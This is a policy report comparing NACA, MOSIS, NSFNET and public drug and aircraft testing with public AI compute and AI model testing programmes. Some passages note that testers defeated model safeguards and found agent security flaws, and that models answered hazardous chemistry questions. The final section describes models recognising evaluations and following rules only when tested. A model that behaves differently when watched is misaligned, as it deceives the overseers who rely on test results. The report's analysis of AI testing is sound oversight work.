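NACA's most famous product came from a different tunnel. Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out like the spokes of a wheel. Air flowing over the cylinders cooled them but also slowed the aircraft. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the solution to a conference for manufacturers at Langley in May 1926, when someone asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated.

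Langley was finishing a tunnel 20 feet across, the largest in the world, driven by two submarine engines. It could hold a real engine and propeller on a full-size fuselage. Fred Weick's team tried ten engine covers, from none at all to one that enclosed the engine completely. Everyone had expected the complete cover to cause overheating. The team added baffles to steer air over the hottest parts and a slot to let it out slightly faster than it came in. The enclosed engine then ran about as cool as a bare one, and the complete cover reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cover did.

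The cowling raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk, a small military aircraft, from 118 to 137 miles an hour. The power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a 16 per cent gain from the same engine implies that the aircraft's drag at any given speed had fallen by about 36 per cent. NACA told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 to install and could save the industry more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given the agency in its history. NACA received the Collier Trophy, American aviation's highest award, for the cowling in 1930.

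Hansen thinks the prize was deserved but that journalists exaggerated the cowling's importance and NACA's publicists took too much credit for its adoption. Cruder cowlings were already in use. Each aircraft needed its own version, and the first tests happened to use aircraft that suited the design. When Langley put cowlings on a three-engined Fokker, the one on the nose worked as expected, but the two under the wings made no difference to speed. Around the same time, Hubert Townend, at the British government's laboratory, developed a simpler ring that also reduced drag. The NACA cowling seems to have been better, since the Martin B-10 bomber gained 30 miles an hour when its maker switched to it from the ring.

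The Fokker's failure led Weick's team to test engines in 21 positions around a wing. They found that the best place was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well in front. After 1932 nearly all American transports and bombers with radial engines on their wings used this layout. The agency's results were open to the whole American industry but not always to other countries. NACA had first sent these data confidentially to the armed forces and American firms, which gave them a lead of several months over European competitors.

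Corneliussen notes in *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* that several observers thought the tunnel deserved the 1929 prize more than the cowling did. This is a fair way to judge a shared facility, because the cowling was a solution to one problem, while the tunnel let engineers quickly find out why the cowling had failed on the Fokker and what to do about it.

### MOSIS and the shared wafer

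Chip makers print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In the late 1970s a researcher testing a new design might have to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a whole wafer, although a typical research chip filled only about a twentieth of it. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto showed in their teaching that students could design working chips using a simple set of rules, and that many designs could share a wafer.

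In 1981 DARPA began paying the Information Sciences Institute, part of the University of Southern California (USC), to offer this as a service called MOSIS. Researchers emailed their designs to MOSIS, which checked that they followed the rules, combined them and ordered the masks and wafers from commercial manufacturers. It then cut up the wafers, packaged the chips and posted them back. If the masks and wafer cost $30,000, 20 researchers sharing them equally would pay $1,500 each, or 5 per cent. Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker* puts the usual cost at 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a whole wafer. By 1988 one small chip could cost as little as $258.

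MOSIS also kept records of each manufacturer's defects and ordered enough copies of each chip to give a researcher at least a 90 per cent chance of receiving one that worked. If 60 per cent of chips were good, for example, two copies would give an 84 per cent chance and three would give 94 per cent, so MOSIS would order three.

MOSIS made 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985, according to its successor, MOSIS 2.0. Over 12 months in 1987 and 1988, the service cost $9 million, about three-quarters of which went to manufacturers. Chips took eight to ten weeks to arrive. MOSIS could have been faster, but its managers kept the price down by waiting for more designs to fill each wafer.

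MOSIS used industry's own equipment, giving researchers a small share of manufacturing capacity that companies sold only in large amounts. It also let them design a chip without knowing how a factory worked, which helped to separate design from manufacturing. Many chip companies today, including Nvidia, design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. MOSIS probably sped up this change by training designers and proving that the arrangement worked, but specialised manufacturers and better design software were also necessary.

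Established companies complained that MOSIS gave free chips to people who might later compete with them. Others objected that the programme never ended, though DARPA is meant to support risky projects and move on. Investors did not want to take it over, because 98 per cent of its customers depended on public money. According to USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), government funding for student chips stopped in 1996, but MOSIS kept making them for free. By then it had commercial customers whose fees could support it.

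Good Science Project contrasts MOSIS with another DARPA programme from the 1980s, which bought computers for researchers and is not remembered as a similar success. MOSIS was a broker and owned no factory, so it could switch to a better manufacturer or a newer process whenever one appeared, whereas a programme that buys machines has to keep using them for years.

### NSFNET and the question of who paid

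The first NSFNET, which opened in 1986, linked six research sites over lines that carried 56,000 bits a second, and traffic soon overwhelmed it. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a group of Michigan universities, to build a faster network with 13 sites. Merit's partners were the computer maker IBM, the telephone company MCI and the state of Michigan.

By mid-1988 NSFNET's new lines carried 1.5 million bits a second. In 1991 the San Diego Supercomputer Center became the first site to send messages over lines carrying 45 million bits a second, and SDSC (1991) described the upgraded network as the fastest openly available for research and education. In a 1990 press release, *High-Speed Future Demonstrated By Nation's Largest Research and Education Computer Network*, the partners calculated the full increase as 672-fold. The number of networks connected to NSFNET grew from about 200 in 1988 to more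 than 50,000 in 1995. Living Internet's *Merit's History* records that demand far exceeded what the partners had imagined.

The NSF spent $57.9 million on this over seven and a half years, or less than $8 million a year, and Michigan gave $5 million. The companies' share is much harder to state because they supplied equipment, lines and engineers, often at a discount, and the value of these contributions depends on how they are priced. For example, a telephone company might normally charge $100,000 a year for a line that costs it $20,000 to run, but charge a public network only $40,000. The company could say it gave away $60,000, while a critic could say it made a $20,000 profit on a line that might otherwise have stood idle.

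People who worked on the project remember the companies as generous. When the routing software failed across the network one Sunday, an IBM researcher produced a fix from home in about two hours. IBM and MCI also gained experience with a technology they hoped to sell. In 1990 they and Merit formed a non-profit company, ANS, which took over much of the network's operation. The following year ANS set up a subsidiary to sell access to businesses. Rivals objected that it was selling the use of a network taxpayers had helped to build. William Schrader, the head of a rival company, PSI, compared the arrangement to giving a national park to a discount store. The NSF's inspector general later reviewed the programme and found no serious problems with its management, but this did not settle what the companies' contributions had been worth.

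Universities contributed as well as the companies. The NSF's grants to regional networks, which connected campuses to the national one, did not cover the full cost, so universities had to pay the rest. Federal funding for the national lines led many others to spend their own money.

The government had planned from early on to withdraw. The Belfer Center's *Commercialization of the Internet* quotes a federal plan of May 1989 in which industry would eventually replace the government as the supplier. The NSF also limited its network to research and education, which left business traffic to private firms and probably helped them find customers. It shut the network down on 30 April 1995, and the regional networks bought their long-distance connections from commercial companies instead.

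### What the three had in common

| | Langley tunnels | MOSIS | NSFNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Better than any firm's | Commercial factories | Faster than other open research networks |
| Main users | Aircraft makers and the armed forces | Universities and publicly funded researchers | Universities and laboratories |
| Price to users | Reports free, private tests at twice their cost | Free to a few hundred dollars for a small chip | No charge for research traffic on the national lines |
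| Results | Mostly published | Designers kept their designs private | Not applicable |
| Public spending | Under $1 million a year for all of NACA in most of the 1920s | $9 million in 1987–88 | $57.9 million from the NSF over 7.5 years |

Only the wind tunnels depended on equipment that no firm had. Open results helped aircraft makers, but MOSIS did well partly because researchers and manufacturers trusted it to keep their secrets. The one advantage all three shared was a low cost of entry. A small aircraft company could read NACA's reports, a student could have a chip made, and a college could join a national network.

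### How AI supercomputers moved to companies

AI researchers need computers more than any other equipment, and ownership of the largest ones has shifted quickly from the public sector to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 of these machines. Governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of their computing power in 2019 and about 15 per cent in early 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and probably miss more company machines than public ones, so the true public share may be lower.

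The performance of the largest public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the largest company machines grew 2.7-fold. As late as June 2023, the most powerful machine in the data was Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 AI chips. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance. If both growth rates held, that share would fall to about 11 per cent in two years.

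The difference in cost was larger still. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's hardware at $7 billion and El Capitan's at $600 million, or 9 per cent as much. On these figures, El Capitan delivered two and a half times as much performance per dollar. However, the Colossus figure is an estimate from chip prices, and public buyers often receive large discounts. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it adds little to the computing available to university researchers.

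### Public programmes

The main American programme for academic researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF and other agencies started as a pilot in 2024. It combines time on public supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from companies. The NSF has since moved to create an operations centre to coordinate it, and in 2026 added a $100 million programme of hubs. At Colossus's cost of about $35,000 per chip, $100 million would buy fewer than 3,000 chips. Anthropic spent roughly that amount on computing and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) points out that NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. NACA had one, but President Hoover still ordered its closure in December 1932, and Congress had to stop him.

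The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is meant to use much larger machines. It would connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. A month earlier, the department had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at its Argonne laboratory. It had also agreed a $1 billion partnership with the chip company AMD, under which companies provide machines and capital, the government provides the site, and both use the computing power. As with NSFNET, this arrangement makes public money go further but makes it hard to tell who is subsidising whom. Since the programme's purpose is scientific discovery, a physicist is more likely to get time on these machines than someone who wants to study how language models learn.

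European governments own their machines more directly. The EU and Germany paid for the JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich, in western Germany, through the EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC. Britain's AI Research Resource gives academics and others time on Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the government has promised to expand the programme's capacity 20-fold by 2030.

| System | Who pays | AI chips | Cost |
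|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | About $7 billion |
| Solstice, planned | US Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 | Not disclosed at launch |
| JUPITER, 2025 | EU and Germany | About 24,000 | €500 million, with running costs |
| Isambard-AI, 2025 | UK government | 5,448 | £225 million |
| NSF hubs, 2026 | US government | About 2,900, if spent on chips at Colossus's price | $100 million |

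Chip counts are a rough guide, because Solstice's chips are newer and faster than the rest. Companies have also built much more since March 2025. On the trend Pilz and colleagues found, the largest machine in June 2026 would have cost about $14 billion.

### Whether the form of support changes the research

A government can give researchers time on its own computers or credits to spend with a company. Trišović and Sivaloganathan compared the two using 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited AI models. They used language models to sort the papers by whether the scientists had adapted a model, used it unchanged or only mentioned it, and to identify the funders each paper thanked.

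About 82 per cent of papers that named no funder cited an open-weight model. After adjustment for field, year and paper length, the share was 5 percentage points higher for publicly funded papers and no different for those with only private funding. The share was 3.8 points lower for papers supported by credits from companies. It was 1.1 points higher for papers supported by gifts of hardware or allocations of supercomputer time, and slightly more of these papers adapted a model. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that this is because a chip will run any model, whereas a credit works only on one company's platform.

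That explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The gap halved after adjusting for model size, and it was no longer statistically significant among the 61,689 papers with full information on the authors' countries. The study also combines general cloud credits, which researchers can use to rent chips and run an open model, with credits that work only for OpenAI's own models. Its hardware category includes gifts from companies as well as public machines, so it does not measure public compute alone. Scientists who already planned to use a closed model would also be more likely to ask for credits.

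The study therefore can't show that NAIRR's credits push scientists towards closed models, but it gives NAIRR a reason to record which kind of support each project receives and how the project uses it. Most such programmes have more applicants than places, so the NSF could also assign some of the support by lottery to test whether the credits have this effect.

### Wind tunnel or MOSIS

Supporters of a very large public machine can argue that public compute should resemble the Langley tunnels. Some findings, such as the Chinchilla rule, appear only in large experiments, so a researcher with a small computer cannot check what companies say about them. Pilz and colleagues note that academics can rent chips from cloud companies, but that renting more than a few thousand at once, even briefly, can cost too much. Government machines were the world's largest until about 2023, so public leadership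 is plausible.

But NACA could build leading wind tunnels at low cost, for reasons that do not apply to AI. Aircraft makers in the 1920s were small. Langley's full-scale tunnel, which opened in 1931 and could hold an entire small aeroplane, cost just over $1 million, less than one year of NACA's budget. It stayed in use for more than 60 years. A copy of Colossus in 2025 would have cost more than twice the annual federal budget for non-defence AI research. It would also have aged quickly, since Colossus had more than 50 times the performance of the world's leading machine six years earlier.

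Munk's tunnel also relied on an exact law. An engineer who matched the Reynolds number could trust results from a model one-twentieth of full size, apart from the effects of eddies. AI researchers can often predict how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but they have no similar rule for predicting whether a new training method will keep its advantage at larger scale or whether a particular behaviour will appear. They therefore sometimes need to run the expensive full-size experiment.

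The case for the MOSIS model starts from the fact that many good ideas have needed little computing. With $100 million, the NSF could give about 700 research groups a year's use of eight H100 chips each, the amount of hardware behind about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Or it could pay for about 45 larger experiments at $2.2 million each, the cost that Barnett's trend implies for 2028. Neither plan requires the government to own any machines.

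MOSIS is an imperfect precedent too. In 1981 nobody else would sell a researcher a twentieth of a wafer, whereas today anyone can rent a single AI chip by the hour. Researchers mostly lack the money, so a public programme that only arranged access would add little. It could still negotiate lower prices, reserve large blocks of chips that a single university could not get, and provide engineers to help people who have never trained a large model. MOSIS did all three for chip fabrication. USC Information Sciences Institute's *MOSIS 2.0 Revives a Legacy* describes a revived version that again offers expert support along with shared wafers.

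On balance, the MOSIS model suits most public AI research better. It is much cheaper, it can switch to better chips as they come on the market, and the history of training methods suggests that it would produce useful results. It is less suited to the few questions that depend on scale. For those, a government would do better to reserve several thousand chips for a few weeks at a time than to build a rival to the companies' largest machines. At $2 per chip-hour, 3,000 chips for four weeks would cost about $4 million. That would be too little to train a leading model, but enough to test whether a promising method still works at a much larger scale.

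### The four questions for shared facilities

NACA supplied aircraft makers with measurements they could not make themselves. MOSIS and NSFNET mainly supplied universities, and industry benefited later from the designs, methods and customers that came out of them. Public compute is like MOSIS and NSFNET in this respect. It gives the leading AI companies almost nothing they lack, so any benefit to them has to come from what other researchers discover and publish.

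A company could have built a large wind tunnel, but it would have had little reason to give its rivals a catalogue of wing shapes. Investors looked at MOSIS and did not think it would make a good business. Renting out AI chips, by contrast, is a very good business, so the market already supplies computers. Public money for compute is therefore justified by the research people do with it, especially work that would earn a company nothing.

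The older facilities were fast enough for their industries. Weick's team had a working cowling about two years after the question at the conference, and MOSIS returned chips in about two months. A government that builds an AI supercomputer has less time. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. At that rate, if a public machine designed to match the current leader takes three years to plan and build, it would open with a sixteenth of the performance of the leader at that time. Renting chips avoids most of that delay, unless committees take a year to allocate them.

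A government would need a budget close to industry's to lead as the Langley wind tunnels did, because it would have to spend billions of dollars on each machine and replace it every few years. It could do what MOSIS did with tens or hundreds of millions a year, and falling computing prices would let the same budget buy more each year.

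## Independent testing of products

Matching AI companies' computing power would cost a government billions of dollars, but checking their products could cost far less, particularly if the law makes the companies prove that the products are safe. Governments have organised such checks in three ways. With new drugs, the maker runs the tests and the state reviews the results. With aircraft, the state lets the maker's own employees do much of the checking. With some medical treatments, the state pays for its own trial. American testing of AI models doesn't yet match any of these, because developers take part voluntarily and the government publishes very little.

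### New drugs and the burden of proof

Before 1962 an American drug company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and its application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

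Congress responded that October with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. A company now also needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug worked. It had to wait for FDA approval before selling the drug, so a reviewer's delay or doubts kept the drug off the market by default.

The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 of 3,443 such products effective. It had judged 1,051 not effective, so companies had been selling nearly a third of the products without being able to show that they worked. The remaining 167 were still undecided.

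The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and harmed patients more than they helped them. The number had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. Delay is still a drawback of this kind of testing.

The FDA inspects some trial sites and factories but seldom runs trials itself. Drug companies pay for the trials, and since 1992 they have also paid a review fee, now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. In 2019 the agency's work on human drugs cost roughly $2 billion, about two-thirds of it from industry fees, while drug companies spent $83 billion on R&D. The FDA can oversee an industry that spends about 40 times as much because each company has to show that its drug is safe and effective. If the agency had to prove that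 a drug was dangerous or useless, it would need laboratories and trials of its own.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs meet safety rules, but it has too few engineers to check every part. The law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen staff oversaw them. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

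The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

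The FAA's failures went beyond delegation. After the first crash, its own analysis suggested that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but the agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying. Delegation can work, since American air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated checks.

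The weakness of delegation is that the regulator relies on the company to say which changes matter. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress changed the law to give the FAA a direct say in which employees are authorised and to limit delegation for critical safety features.

### ALLHAT, a test of drugs already on sale

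The trials a company runs to get a drug approved may not tell patients what they need to know. To sell a new blood-pressure drug, a company had to show that it lowered blood pressure, usually compared with a placebo, but not that it prevented more heart attacks than a cheap older drug. In 1994 the NIH's heart institute began a trial called ALLHAT to test whether newer drugs did.

The trial enrolled 42,418 patients aged 55 or over at 623 clinics, mostly in the United States. It assigned them at random to chlorthalidone, an old diuretic that helps the kidneys remove salt and water, or to one of three newer drugs. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The organisers stopped giving one of the newer drugs, doxazosin, in 2000, because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic. The table, taken from the results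 published in December 2002, gives the share of the remaining patients who suffered each outcome within six years.

| Outcome | Chlorthalidone (old) | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary disease | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

The old drug prevented heart attacks as well as the others did, was better at preventing heart failure, and cost a few cents a day. The comparison with lisinopril is less clear because patients taking lisinopril had slightly higher blood pressure during the trial, which may explain some of their strokes.

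No company had a good reason to pay for all of ALLHAT, which cost about $130 million. Chlorthalidone was out of patent, so any company could make it. A manufacturer that earned a cent of profit per tablet would have had to sell 13 billion extra tablets to recover the cost, enough to treat about 36 million people for a year, while its rivals sold the same drug without having paid for the trial. The makers of the newer drugs risked losing sales worth billions. Pfizer, which made amlodipine and doxazosin, did contribute money and tablets, so a company may support a public trial that it hopes will favor its drug.

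ALLHAT changed medical practice less than its organisers hoped, and prescriptions for diuretics rose only modestly. Its results could inform doctors, who were also hearing from the companies' sales staff, but could not keep a drug off the market as the FDA can.

| | FDA drug approval | FAA delegation | ALLHAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The company | Company employees acting for the FAA | Researchers paid by the NIH |
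| Who pays most of the cost | The company | The company | The government |
| What happens without good evidence | The company cannot sell the drug | The FAA may not notice the gap | Doctors carry on as before |

### The June 2026 order on AI testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets out a voluntary process for one danger, the use of AI for hacking. Security agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold score. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and so is a "covered frontier model".

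A developer can ask the government to make this decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let organisations such as power companies strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

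The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that developers can decline to take part in the review, that the threshold may cover too few models, and that the review may be too short to find a problem. The order also provided no new money.

A White House official said in August that the voluntary AI testing framework was complete and on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the administration did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 10 September, the administration had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

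It is equally hard to establish which companies take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join a review to which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted models. Two months later, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

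Companies may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this can happen has a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. But an AI company has no published rules to follow or to cite in an appeal, whereas a drug company can read the FDA's rules before it designs a trial.

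A classified benchmark should be less contaminated than a public one, but outside experts cannot find mistakes in it, and buyers of AI products learn nothing from the results.

### CAISSI's shrinking public role

NIST has only a consulting role under the order, although it houses the testing centre CAISSI. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

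Its earlier work showed that a small public tester could find flaws that a company had missed despite having every reason to look for them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's staff had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

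The centre has since had trouble keeping staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director of the centre, which receives $10 million a year. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

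#### The dispute over independence

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

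Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. The government says it had problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Others told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more influence and money.

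The government's reason is plausible, because test results are of little use if the people who decide whether to release a model never see them. But officials could receive the results without supervising the testers. Ending publication is more worrying than the new reporting line, because outsiders could check published reports for signs of interference no matter who supervised the testers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the NSA decides. These centres take little outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

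An extra assessor would take time, but the proposal is sensible. The federation's diagnosis is less convincing, because the FDA also sets standards and applies them. Companies and doctors can examine the FDA's standards and challenge its decisions in public, but nobody can do that with a classified benchmark. The NSA also carries out hacking operations, so it may see a powerful model as something to use as well as guard against.

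### DualChem and the division of work with Scale AI

CAISSI's partners can still publish. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, that could serve a useful or a harmful purpose. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

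Scale tested about 30 leading models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even after identifying a question as potentially dangerous.

That second finding is more useful than the scores because it points to something developers could fix. The scores measure only a model's knowledge of chemistry, not whether a beginner could use its answers to make anything dangerous. Testing that would take an experiment comparing people who had the model's help with people who did not. With 600 questions, chance could also move a score of 67 per cent by almost 4 points in either direction.

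The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale built the test and kept the questions out of models' training data. This let a centre with $10 million a year produce a benchmark it might not have managed alone. It also created a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops some of the models such a benchmark is meant to test, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem, but a public tester that relies on the industry's suppliers cannot be fully independent of the industry.

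### Britain's larger institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Its budget is about £66 million a year. The Associated Press puts the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, at about an eighth of the British institute's, though most leading AI developers are American.

The British institute has published more of its work. In a December 2025 report on frontier AI trends, it said it had tested more than 30 models for abilities such as hacking and giving expert help with biology. Its staff found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, but the work was becoming harder. They needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Results like these show governments which safeguards are improving and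 give developers with weaker ones a reason to catch up.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI has given it versions of models with fewer protections and non-public details of safeguards. Its work shows that a voluntary arrangement can produce good research, but not what would happen if a company refused access to a model it expected to fail.

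### What thorough testing would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much money CAISI would need to carry out its tasks in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. It put current funding at about $15 million a year, counting the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A limited centre that could run basic tests and write basic standards would need $26 million, and a fully equipped one up to $84 million.

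| Part of the $84 million estimate | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

Most of the money would go on staff. IFP assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so CAISSI's present $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 and nothing else. Computing would account for 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. The tester doesn't need a supercomputer because the developer has already paid to train the model.

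The estimate may be too low. It assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major changes, but many AI benchmarks have become too easy for leading models within a year or two. Tests of models that work for hours or days also cost more than lists of questions. If each attempt at a long task costs $200, testing one model on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, costs $200,000. Even twice the estimated annual budget would be less than Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in two days in the third quarter of 2026.

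IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That figure looks too high. The institute's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the same share of a $7 trillion federal budget would be about $350 million.

The US government may provide more money. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the estimate for a limited centre. ArcaMax reported on a draft bill from June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since authorisation only sets a limit.

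### Whether testing carries over best to AI

Some advocates think independent testing is the public role best suited to frontier AI. They argue that a developer cannot buy an independent judgement of its own product, and that testing costs far less than training. The figures above support the claim about cost, but the claim about independence needs more evidence, because AI companies already hire outsiders to test their models and will soon hire more.

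In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

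An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors can report falsely when the companies they audit hire them. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which was run with the state regulator and changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

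The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. An AI company with a reputation to protect may also behave better than a factory. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that how auditors get their work affects what they report. But the Gujarat auditors were private firms throughout. The government needed only to choose them, pay them and check their work, rather than measure the smoke itself. Governments might be able to leave AI testing to private firms in the same way, except for tests that require classified knowledge.

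#### Access, staff and models that recognise a test

Testers of AI models depend on the companies that make them for access. The most useful tests often require a version of a model without its usual safeguards, or information about how they work, and a company can stop providing either if it dislikes the results. A tester that will need the company's help again may hesitate to publish harsh criticism. The FDA has less reason to worry about this, because a drug company that withholds data can't sell its drug.

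Skilled staff are also scarce. IFP based its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, but leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times as much. In an office with a few dozen employees, one or two resignations could end a line of testing. More funding would help only if the government could also pay higher salaries.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem with no parallel in medicine. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have identified the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

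Suppose a model breaks a security rule in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises four-fifths of tests as tests and always follows the rule in those. A tester would see violations in only 1 per cent of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

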